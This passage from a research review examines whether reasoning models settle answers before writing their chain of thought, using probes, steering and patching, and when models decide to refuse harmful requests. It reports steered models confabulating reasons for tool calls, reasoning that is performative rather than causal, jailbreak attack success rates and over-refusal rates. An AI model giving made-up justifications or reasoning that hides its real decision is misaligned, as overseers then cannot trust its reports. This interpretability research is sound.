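When steering induced a tool call, the model nearly always justified it poorly. The judges agreed on 161 of these responses across both models and benchmarks, and classed 108 as confabulated support and 48 as constraint override. In one case, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted the same problem and then set the volume to 100.

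When steering suppressed a tool call, by contrast, only 4 of the 88 flips that the judges agreed on involved confabulated support. In 32 the argument wavered, in 29 the model hedged at length, and in 23 it argued fluently against using the tool. For example, when a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B originally searched for one immediately. Under steering, it questioned whether the tool needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more details.

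The tasks may explain much of the contrast. A model that originally made no call often had no suitable tool or lacked necessary information, so it could hardly justify a call without inventing something or ignoring an obstacle, whereas declining to use a suitable tool requires only an excuse. The results still show that a model can produce a plausible-looking rationale for a decision caused by steering, but they don't show how often models do this without steering.

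Esakkiraja and colleagues propose, for future work, penalising a model during training when a probe can confidently predict its decision before it reasons. The penalty would also apply to easy requests, for which an immediate decision is reasonable.

### What the steering experiments leave open

Both studies take the steering vector from states before the reasoning, but neither steers only those states. Cox and colleagues start steering after the prompt, so they never alter the state from which their probe reads the answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues alter the prompt's states and then keep steering throughout the response. In either experiment, answers could flip because the direction affects the later reasoning or the final answer, even if the state before the reasoning had no lasting influence. The studies therefore show that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the early state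 determines it.

A related experiment suggests that much of steering's effect on the answer can pass through the reasoning. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B with vectors for emotions such as fear while it chose between safe and risky bets. Steering only the reasoning shifted the choices in broadly similar ways to steering the whole response on several tasks, so the steering did not need to act on the answer directly. Cox and colleagues left this control to future work, but the experiment here steered emotions rather than answers and tested only one steering strength.

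To test whether the early state fixes the answer, an experimenter would have to change that state once and then let the model generate without further intervention. Two existing methods allow this. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) steers selected tokens at the start and end of the prompt and stops before generation begins. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the keys and values once, changing the vectors that a model stores for earlier tokens and uses to generate later ones.

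The experiment could run as follows:

1. Edit the prompt's states along the answer direction, and stop before the first reasoning token.
2. Force an immediate answer, to check that the edit can change an answer at all.
3. Let the model reason freely, many times per question, with the edit, without it, and with an equally large edit in an unrelated direction.
4. Paste reasoning from edited runs after the original prompt, and reasoning from original runs after the edited prompt, and read the answers.

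Without the second step, a failed edit would look like a robust answer. The steering experiment by Han and colleagues failed a similar check. The method in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* is an example of a one-off change. It replaces the state at the last prompt token with one from a run that reasoned, and the model then answers directly. Because there is no reasoning between the change and the answer, this method covers only the second step.

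Swapping the texts in the last step would separate the routes by which an early state could affect the answer. Macar and colleagues used the same technique to study hints, moving reasoning from a prompt with a hint to one without. The table shows the result to expect for each possibility if it alone were true.

| Prompt state | Source of the reasoning | If the state sets the answer directly | If the state works through the text | If the state has no lasting effect |
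|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Edited run | Flips | Flips | Stays |
| Edited | Original run | Flips | Stays | Stays |
| Original | Edited run | Stays | Flips | Stays |

Only the pattern in the third column would fit a model that decides first and then writes reasoning that doesn't affect its answer. Real results would probably fall between the columns. The pasted text would also have to stop before it states an answer, or the model might copy that answer, as in Garcia's experiments.

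*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that briefly steering a model at the start of its response can still affect how it formats its final answer after it has reasoned. The researchers do not know whether a lasting internal state or the text already written carries the effect forward.

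## When do models work the answer out as they reason?

Some answers can be read before the reasoning starts, while others form only as the model writes. Boppana and colleagues measured this difference in two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from the much harder GPQA-Diamond.

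At successive points in each reasoning text, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- An attention probe read the hidden states of all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering made the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to favour, or replied "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. For example, one question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe was more than 90% confident in option B from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

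### How quickly the text catches up

To put a number on the contrast, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the text. They then compared the slopes of the curves, averaged over steps of 5% of the text:

performativity = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over the text, while the monitor's rises from 40% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.55, so performativity is 0.40. The same formula works with forced answers in place of the probe.

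| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's score falls almost to zero on the hard questions, while GPT-OSS 120B's falls by only about half. The GPT-OSS figures are less certain, because its texts have fewer steps and its probe worked less well on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and used them on GPQA-Diamond unchanged. Averaged over the text, the probes predicted 68% of R1's answers there and 51% of GPT-OSS 120B's.

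The measure also doesn't count a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout, performativity would be 0. R1's 0.012 therefore means that the two improved at about the same rate, and the text may still have left out information that the probe could read. The MMLU scores depend partly on the monitor's instructions, which were to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. If the monitor had guessed sooner, its accuracy might have started higher and the performativity score might have been lower.

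Boppana and colleagues do not use "performative" to imply deception. Training rewards R1 for reasoning that leads to correct answers, but not for stating an answer as soon as it has one.

### Why one token was not enough

A linear probe that read a single token's hidden state predicted R1's MMLU answers only 31.9% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text. Always choosing the most common letter would score about 28%. The attention probe scored 88.0%. In its simplest form, such a probe learns a vector q that decides how much weight each token gets, and a matrix W that turns the weighted average into a prediction:

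weightₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

prediction = W Σₜ weightₜ hₜ

The state of a token in the middle of a sentence mainly has to help produce the next word, so it has little need to include the final answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that only certain tokens represent the answer, and that the attention probe can find these and weight them heavily. Cox and colleagues succeeded with one token because they always read the same one, at the end of the prompt.

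To check that the attention probe was not solving the questions itself, the researchers retrained it on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. This is a weak check, like other control tasks with new test questions. Han and colleagues provide better evidence. Their attention probe on Qwen3-8B usually predicted the model's answer even when that answer was wrong.

### Stopping as soon as the probe is confident

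If the later reasoning adds little, stopping early should reduce accuracy only slightly. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this cut tokens by 67.7% and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it cut tokens by 33.4%, and accuracy was 100.8% of the original, a difference of about one question. For GPT-OSS 120B, it cut tokens by 61.3% on MMLU and kept 94.9% of the original accuracy, and it cut tokens by 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond and kept 98.2%.

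Even on MMLU, the probe needed about a third of R1's text to reach this level of confidence. Many answers were still open for part of the reasoning, even though they look settled from the start on an average curve. The lost accuracy may come from mistakes that R1 would have corrected later, or from the probe misreading R1's answer.

### Does "wait" mean that the model is unsure?

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". If R1 wrote these just as often when its answer was settled, they would be performative. The monitor labelled backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations as inflection points. Boppana and colleagues then compared the texts in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout with all the others.

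Of R1's 522 MMLU texts, 215 met this standard. They averaged 0.020 inflection points per step (a step is a paragraph), and the rest averaged 0.045. For GPT-OSS 120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. In both models, inflection points were about twice as common when the probe was less confident.

This doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Judging by the overall rates, roughly 15% of R1's inflection points and 10% of GPT-OSS 120B's were in the confident texts. The remaining texts don't necessarily contain a large shift either, since they would include one that stayed at 85% confidence throughout. Question difficulty alone could also produce the pattern, because a hard question might lower the probe's confidence and make the model write "wait" more often, even if no particular "wait" coincided with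 a change in its answer.

Timing would be better evidence. Boppana and colleagues looked for inflection points within 10 steps of a belief shift, which they defined as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer between two steps. In R1's reasoning on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-OSS 120B. In the main text, they report that inflection points tend to come before shifts on both sets of questions. In an appendix, they report that reconsiderations on MMLU were more likely after a shift (59%) than in stretches without one (35%), and that the pattern reversed on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed with the window size and the shift threshold.

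A change of mind in a model's text can coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. In one example, R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in option B, which would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to option C. But readers can't assume that every "wait" marks such a change, especially since Scalena and colleagues found that models keep hedging after their answers have settled.

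### Arithmetic in several steps

The best evidence that models compute answers as they reason comes from problems whose intermediate results a researcher can track. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models solved nearly all of them after seeing three worked examples in the prompt that wrote out each step.

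The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, token position and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum in the test problems appeared in the training problems, so the probes could not memorise results. The table gives the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B before and during the reasoning.

| Problem | Variable | Calculations needed | Before reasoning | During reasoning |
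|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

The probe could read a number that the problem stated outright, but it read a two-step answer only 17.9% of the time. Even that score may reflect guessing, because five of the other eight models scored exactly 17.8% on the same kind of problem, which is what a probe would score by always guessing the most common digit. The highest score before reasoning was 26.0%, for Llama 3.1 8B. During the reasoning, every model's score rose above 93%.

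Kudo and colleagues also replaced some of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states with states from a different problem (activation patching). Replacing states in the written steps could switch the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing states in the problem statement had little effect. Changing the matching equation in the problem statement also had almost no effect on intermediate results, such as the 5 in "B = 5". However, the researchers fixed all the text before the number they were testing, and that text already contained what the model needed, such as "B = 2 + 3" just before "B = 5". The experiment shows that the model uses its written steps once they exist, but it doesn't test whether an early state would influence steps that the model writes freely.

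In a repeat of this study on Qwen2.5-7B, Merin likewise found no evidence that the model computes the intermediate result before it starts reasoning, although the swaps were inconclusive at those early positions. When the model had to answer immediately, it solved 69% of such problems. It can therefore often do both steps without writing them down, but there is no sign that it does so when it is about to write them out. A low probe score before the reasoning therefore doesn't mean that the model needs the reasoning to reach the answer.

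### Parity, where the last digit can change everything

A task that models can't do in one pass gives a cleaner test. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B and a Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained to reason on the study's 12 tasks did little better than guessing. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small neural network that predicts the final answer from one token's hidden state.

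As the trained Qwen2.5-7B counted through the sequence, the probe's score for the final answer stayed at about 0.5 through the second-to-last digit, then jumped from 0.51 to 0.97 after the last one. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point. The precise answer appeared only when the count was complete, one step before the model stated it.

The late jump partly reflects the task, because the last digit can turn an even count into an odd one, so a person counting through the list would not know the answer any sooner. The result is still evidence against the idea that the model works out the parity from the prompt and then writes a count for show.

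On general-knowledge and common-sense questions, the probe found a signal in the first few tokens of reasoning. Its predictions were correct less often than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning, which were less accurate than the answers the model gave with reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model starts with only a vague impression of the answer. The probe may have underestimated that impression, though, because it reads a single token, an approach that failed on R1.

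They also used the early signal to decide when to skip reasoning. They measured the entropy of the probe's prediction over 20 possible answer tokens and divided it by ln 20 so that it ran from 0 to 1. If this value fell below 0.1 at any of the first five tokens of reasoning, the model stopped reasoning and answered directly. Qwen3-32B skipped reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and no parity questions. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by 0.03 points.

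The probe also could not reliably predict how long the reasoning would be, except on tasks where that length follows from the length of the input. When the researchers trained it to predict upcoming words, its accuracy declined for words further ahead, especially on knowledge questions. These failures suggest that the models did not begin with a detailed plan of the text, although a model can have settled on an answer without planning how to explain it.

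### Moving a state from the reasoning into a direct answer

If reasoning produces something the model lacked at the start, copying a hidden state from the reasoning into a run that has to answer directly should help that run. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of them with reasoning and 8.7% without. They replaced the hidden state at the end of the direct prompt with the state of one reasoning token, then let the model continue.

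For 99.5% of the problems, at least one transfer led to the right answer. That figure is less impressive given that trying every token at half the layers allows close to 3,000 attempts per problem. But disruption alone doesn't explain most of the successes, because when the researchers replaced the states that had worked with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still produced the right answer.

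After a transfer, the model was right 62.5% of the time when the new state made it write out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% and 22.0%). If the states mainly stored a finished answer, the later ones should have worked better. Many of them seem instead to start the model on a calculation that it then has to carry out.

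*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a November 2026 follow-up, reports a much larger effect across 25 tasks. For each question, the follow-up averages the reasoning states whose transfer gave the right answer (c⁺) and those whose transfer failed (c⁻), and forms the direction

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Before the model wrote anything, the researchers rotated the state at the end of the direct prompt once so that it pointed along d. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with full reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with full reasoning. Both models wrote about 19 tokens per question, a tenth of the length of their usual reasoning.

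The gain is real, but the researchers used the correct answer to build each direction. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", any state that pushes the model towards "yes" counts as a success, so d may be only a push towards "yes". The gain disappeared when the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task. This could be because pushes towards "yes" and "no" cancelled out, or because each question had its own solution. Trying to predict the direction from the prompt alone brought no improvement either.

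On arithmetic, the model still wrote out some of its work. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 39 tokens on GSM8K problems, compared with 179 in its normal reasoning, and the shorter text included steps such as "$21 + $50 = $71". The experiments show that reasoning states can carry something useful that the direct run lacks, but not that the model has a complete answer to an arithmetic problem before it calculates.

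### Difficulty, kind of task, size and family

MMLU's questions are easier than GPQA-Diamond's and rely more on recall. Either difference could explain why R1's answers settle earlier on MMLU. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* helps separate the two explanations. Corrupting a reasoning step led Gemma 2 9B to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, which requires several steps but is easy for the model. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts, which is mostly recall.

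A question's difficulty for the model therefore seems to predict the effect of an error better than whether the question needs recall or calculation. But a harmless error is not evidence that the model decided early, because a model can work out an answer as it writes and still correct a wrong number or redo an easy sum. Garcia found that Qwen 2.5 models had under 5% of their correct GSM8K answers after one reasoning step.

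Whether a model can reach an answer in one pass is the more useful guide to when it settles on that answer. A model can usually recall a well-known fact in one pass, but it can't count through a long sequence that way. This explains why difficulty and the kind of task both matter, and why difficulty has to be measured for each model. The two-step sums are an exception, since Qwen2.5-7B can often solve them in one pass but seems to work them out only as it writes the steps. The worked examples in the prompt may have taught it to do this.

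Larger models can answer more questions in one pass, which fits Boppana and colleagues' results on size. They repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Averaged over the whole text, the probe's accuracy was:

| Model | Probe accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 55.4% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 64.5% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 73.4% |
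| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 88.0% |

For the 1.5B model, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply in the second half of the text, while for R1 it was high almost immediately. The small models also started from Qwen 2.5 and were trained differently, so size is not the only difference. Their answers may vary more between samples, which would limit the accuracy of any early probe. At 14B, the probes failed at most layers, possibly because their training was unstable. The trend is plausible, but this comparison can't establish how much of it is due to size.

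Behavioural tests support the same conclusion. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5 was right about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The length of question that the best models can answer at that rate has doubled about every year since 2019. Later models may therefore not need written reasoning for questions that require it today.

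Written reasoning still helps recent models on longer problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about long chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations. Moving from no reasoning to the lowest reasoning setting raised the model's accuracy by 20.6 percentage points.

Models of similar size can also differ. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Ye, Wong and colleagues corrupted one reasoning step, cut off the rest and measured the change in the model's margin in favour of the right answer. On a set of logic problems, the margin fell by 84% for Llama 3.1 8B and 21% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. It rose by 52.5% for Gemma 2 9B, which solved 99% of the problems, so the reasoning seems to have hindered an answer the model could reach without it. The researchers tested one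 model per family, with 100 problems per task, so their results can't separate the effect of family from that of training or size.

Whether a model was trained to reason may matter as much as its family. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors led to a wrong answer in 62.8% of cases on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B, but in 2.7% for R1-Distill 7B. R1-Distill's rate rose modestly on tasks where it was less accurate, to 5.1% on GSM8K, where it was right 38.5% of the time, and to 16.8% on the hardest tasks, where it was right a fifth of the time. The two models' samples are not strictly comparable, because for R1-Distill the researchers kept only the longer answers.

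The largest models in these probe studies, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, are both from 2025. Kudo and colleagues used models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues went up to 32 billion, and both patching studies used models of 7 and 8 billion. None of these studies probed the leading closed models, whose hidden states outside researchers can't access. The tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 measure what those models can answer without writing, not when they settle on an answer if they are free to write. The two can differ widely, as Qwen2.5-7B's results on two-step sums show.

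## Do models choose to refuse or comply before they think?

When a chat model that doesn't reason receives a harmful request, it chooses whether to help almost at once, because its first words are something like "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure". Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that refusals in such models depend heavily on the first few tokens of the response, a weakness known as shallow safety alignment.

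A reasoning model could use its thinking to weigh a request before choosing whether to refuse or comply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the model could make this choice at the end of the prompt, anywhere in the reasoning text, or when it moves to the answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that the choice usually comes very early and that the thinking does little to improve it.

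Two rates measure how well a model chooses between refusing and complying. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests it complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

### Which prompts are clear-cut?

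Ri and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 20B. The 2,500 harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests, and FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about risks to national security and public safety. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from three sets of requests that can look dangerous. Four safety classifiers judged each final response but not the thinking. For a yes-or-no label, a response counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it as one.

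The table gives the percentage of wrong choices, meaning compliance with harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones. The main test did not include AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests.

| Prompts | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Phi-4 | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 11.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| WildJailbreak (harmful) | 85.7 | 68.0 | 47.6 | 23.0 |
| FORTRESS (harmful) | 91.2 | 88.7 | 51.1 | 44.9 |
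| CoCoNot (harmless) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 7.9 | 16.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 6.4 | 23.8 | 45.8 | 58.1 |

The models rarely go wrong on AdvBench and CoCoNot, so choosing early is reasonable there, as it is for an easy factual question. But only 379 of the prompts in the main test came from CoCoNot. On most of the other prompts, at least some of the models often chose wrongly, which left plenty of errors for deliberation to correct.

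### Reading the outcome from the first token

For the probe experiment, Ri and colleagues added two more sets of harmless prompts, for a total of 6,750. They took the last-layer hidden state of the first thinking token, reduced it to 100 numbers, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final response would be a refusal. They tested the probe on prompts it hadn't been trained on.

Within each pool, the probe's AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was 76 to 88%.

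With the two pools combined, the AUC rose to between 0.90 and 0.97, partly because the combined task is easier. Many of the pairs now consist of a harmful prompt that the model refused and a harmless one that it answered, and a probe that detected only whether a prompt was harmful would rank those pairs correctly. In the main test, GPT-OSS 20B refused 73.5% of the harmful prompts and 44.9% of the harmless ones, so such a probe would reach an AUC of about 0.65. The scores within each pool are therefore the ones to rely on.

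Ri and colleagues also trained a text baseline that saw only the first word of the thinking. Its AUC on the combined pools was 0.50 to 0.60, so the first word alone predicts the outcome little better than chance. For Olmo the AUC was exactly 0.500 with no spread, as it would be if every text began with the same token.

This control doesn't measure how well a classifier could predict refusal from the prompt, and neither the paper nor its appendices report a control that does. The table above suggests that this omission matters, since GPT-OSS 20B refused 58% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts but only 3% of CoCoNot prompts. A predictor using only which of the three harmless sets a prompt came from would have an AUC of about 0.67. That is well below 0.84, but a classifier that also used topics and phrasing might come closer.

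### When the signal appears

In Ri and colleagues' notation, the probe reads the model's state after it has written one token of its thinking. To test for the signal before thinking starts, they used 20 more probes, spaced evenly from the start of the user's request to the end of the input. In all four models, the signal was weak over most of the prompt but rose sharply near the end, so it is present before any thinking.

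The sharp rise is consistent with the model choosing whether to refuse or comply once it has processed the request. But some requests become harmful, or clearly harmless, only in their last few words, and a probe can't predict the outcome from words the model hasn't processed yet.

During the thinking, the two groups of states first became harder to tell apart and then easier again. Ri and colleagues measured this with a ratio,

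J = ‖μ_refuse − μ_comply‖² / (total variance within the two groups)

where each μ is the average state of the texts that ended in that outcome. J was high at the first thinking token, fell through the middle and rose at the end. Five more models had the same pattern, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

J may have dipped because the variance within each group rose, rather than because the model became less certain. If the averages are 2 apart and the variance is 8, J is 2²/8 = 0.5. If the variance doubles to 16, J falls to 0.25, even though the averages are still 2 apart. Nearly all the texts begin with the same few words and then diverge, which would raise the variance within each group.

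### Noticing harm and deciding to refuse

A signal that predicts refusal could only be recording that the request looks harmful. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports that a medical model's internal states, while it was still reading, expressed a safety concern for 11 of 14 requests that it went on to refuse and for none of 20 harmless ones. The same concern appeared for the six harmful requests that it then complied with. The samples are small, but they show that a model can register harm without refusing.

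Ri and colleagues' scores on harmful prompts avoid the simplest form of this problem, because a probe that only detected harm would give all those prompts the same score. Their probe could still be tracking how obvious the harm is.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell refusals of AdvBench requests from replies to ordinary chat prompts, then applied it to every token of the thinking. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's refusal score climbed, stayed high for most of the thinking and dropped at the last few tokens before the answer. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which are better aligned, had little or no drop.

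The researchers interpret the plateau of high probe scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe may have learned to detect harmful requests rather than refusal, because every refusal in its training data came from a harmful request and every other reply from a harmless one. In that case, the plateau shows only that the model represented the request as harmful.

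The next results don't depend on that interpretation. When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short, the models they tested refused more often. Switching off about 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, lowered the attack success rate to below 10%. Whether these models refused therefore still depended on what happened after the prompt.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, also found an early signal that was far from complete. They gave only harmful requests to models trained to reason about maths and science, with no further safety training. Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of safe responses a probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any thinking to between 75 and 80 after all of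 it. Random guesses that matched the overall rate of safe responses scored 27 in a related test. However, they trained the probe on states from the end of the thinking, so its scores may understate the signal at the start.

### What the opening word gives away

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). The vast majority began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused, so an opening "Okay" is not a sign that the model will help. This agrees with the poor results of Ri and colleagues' first-word baseline.

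Yang and colleagues also tracked a refusal signal through the hidden states. From ordinary chat models of the same families, they extracted one refusal direction vₗ for each of the L layers. The signal at token t is

Sₜ = (1/L) Σₗ (hₗ,ₜ · vₗ)

On harmful prompts, the reasoning models' signal partly tracked the chat models' signal until the end of the prompt. It then fell sharply at the first generated token, while the chat models' signal stayed high.

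This seems to conflict with Ri and colleagues, who could predict the outcome well at the first token. Both results can be true, because Yang and colleagues measured how strong the signal is, while the probe measures how prompts rank by it. If the signal falls from 8 to 3 for a prompt the model will refuse and from 5 to 0 for one it will answer, it has collapsed for both but is still higher for the prompt the model will refuse.

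The fall may also reflect the opening word more than safety. At this point a chat model is about to write "I'm sorry", whereas the reasoning model is about to write "Okay". Yang and colleagues found the relevant parts of the chat models using the difference in score between "Sure" and "I" as the next word, so their directions probably capture some of that difference in wording. The signal also dropped on harmless prompts in the 8-billion-parameter model, though not in the 7-billion-parameter one.

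Making the thinking begin with the word "Safety" lowered the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. The researchers don't report results for a neutral word, so some of the effect could come from breaking the usual opening. Either way, the prompt had not fixed the outcome in these models.

They then trained a single artificial token to have the same effect. When placed just before the thinking, it cut the attack success rate on the 8B model to 2.2%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.2% to 11.6%. A token trained the same way but placed before the prompt left the attack success rate at 41.9%.

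### How settled is the outcome after a fifth of the thinking?

To test whether the thinking leaves the outcome open, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning texts per prompt. They cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length and sampled eight final responses from every cut. If q is the share of those eight that are refusals, then

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q), averaged over the texts

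| Refusal rate q | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4q(1 − q) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0 |

The average was already below 0.2 in every model with 20% of the thinking, and it fell further with more. If all the texts were alike, each would give the same outcome at least 95% of the time. But the expected average with eight samples would also be low, about 0.18, if four-fifths of the texts were completely settled and the rest were coin flips.

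The measure compares only responses from the same cut, which the model gives without finishing its thinking. If a text produced eight refusals at the 20% mark and eight compliances at the 80% mark, the measure would miss the change because the variance is 0 at both. Ri and colleagues' conclusion that later thinking rarely changes the outcome requires comparing q from one cut to the next, which the measure doesn't do. Their overall rates did shift with the amount of thinking, and most of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests after more thinking.

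The model could also be making its choice within the first fifth. Suppose four of the eight texts for a prompt always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance. The continuation variance is 0, yet the model refuses half the time. If q̄ is the average of q over the texts, the total variation splits into two parts:

4q̄(1 − q̄) = average of 4q(1 − q) + 4 × (variance of q between texts)

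Here that gives 1 = 0 + 4 × 0.25. All the variation is between texts, which started from the same prompt and diverged somewhere in their first fifth. Ri and colleagues report only the first part. The success of their probe suggests evenly divided prompts are uncommon, since no early probe could predict the outcomes of such prompts.

### Different reasoning texts from the same prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the variation between texts directly. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five reasoning texts and then five responses from each text. A second model scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table gives the average standard deviation of those scores.

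| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

They conclude that the reasoning text influences the outcome, because holding it constant reduces the spread. Some reduction would occur even if the text had no influence. Suppose one of a prompt's 25 responses complies purely by chance. The standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 responses but averages only 0.08 within the groups of five, because it is 0.4 for one group and 0 for the other four. Halving the spread is therefore weak evidence of influence, but the fall of more than 90% for GPT-OSS 20B is too large to explain this way.

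GPT-OSS 20B's spread was small to begin with, so on most prompts all five texts led to the same outcome. The model may have chosen early, or its reasoning may reliably reach the same conclusion. OpenAI trained this model to reason over written safety rules, a method called deliberative alignment.

For some prompts, the texts split clearly between compliance and refusal. For one prompt, two of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's five texts led to compliance in all ten responses sampled from them, and the other three always led to refusal.

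For 32 such prompts per model, the researchers kept the first sentence of the thinking, then the first two, and so on. From each opening, the model wrote the rest of the thinking and the answer ten times. Unlike forcing an answer, this lets the later thinking change the outcome. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. For one request, one opening led to almost full compliance, while another with nearly the same meaning led to refusal in all 15 continuations. The same openings had broadly similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

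On these prompts, whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused or complied depended on which of two similar sentences it happened to write first. It had not chosen before it began to think, but it hardly deliberated either. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that distillation teaches a model the form of deliberation without its function, though their two models also differ in size. They picked these prompts because the outcomes were divided, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are.

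### Does thinking change the choice?

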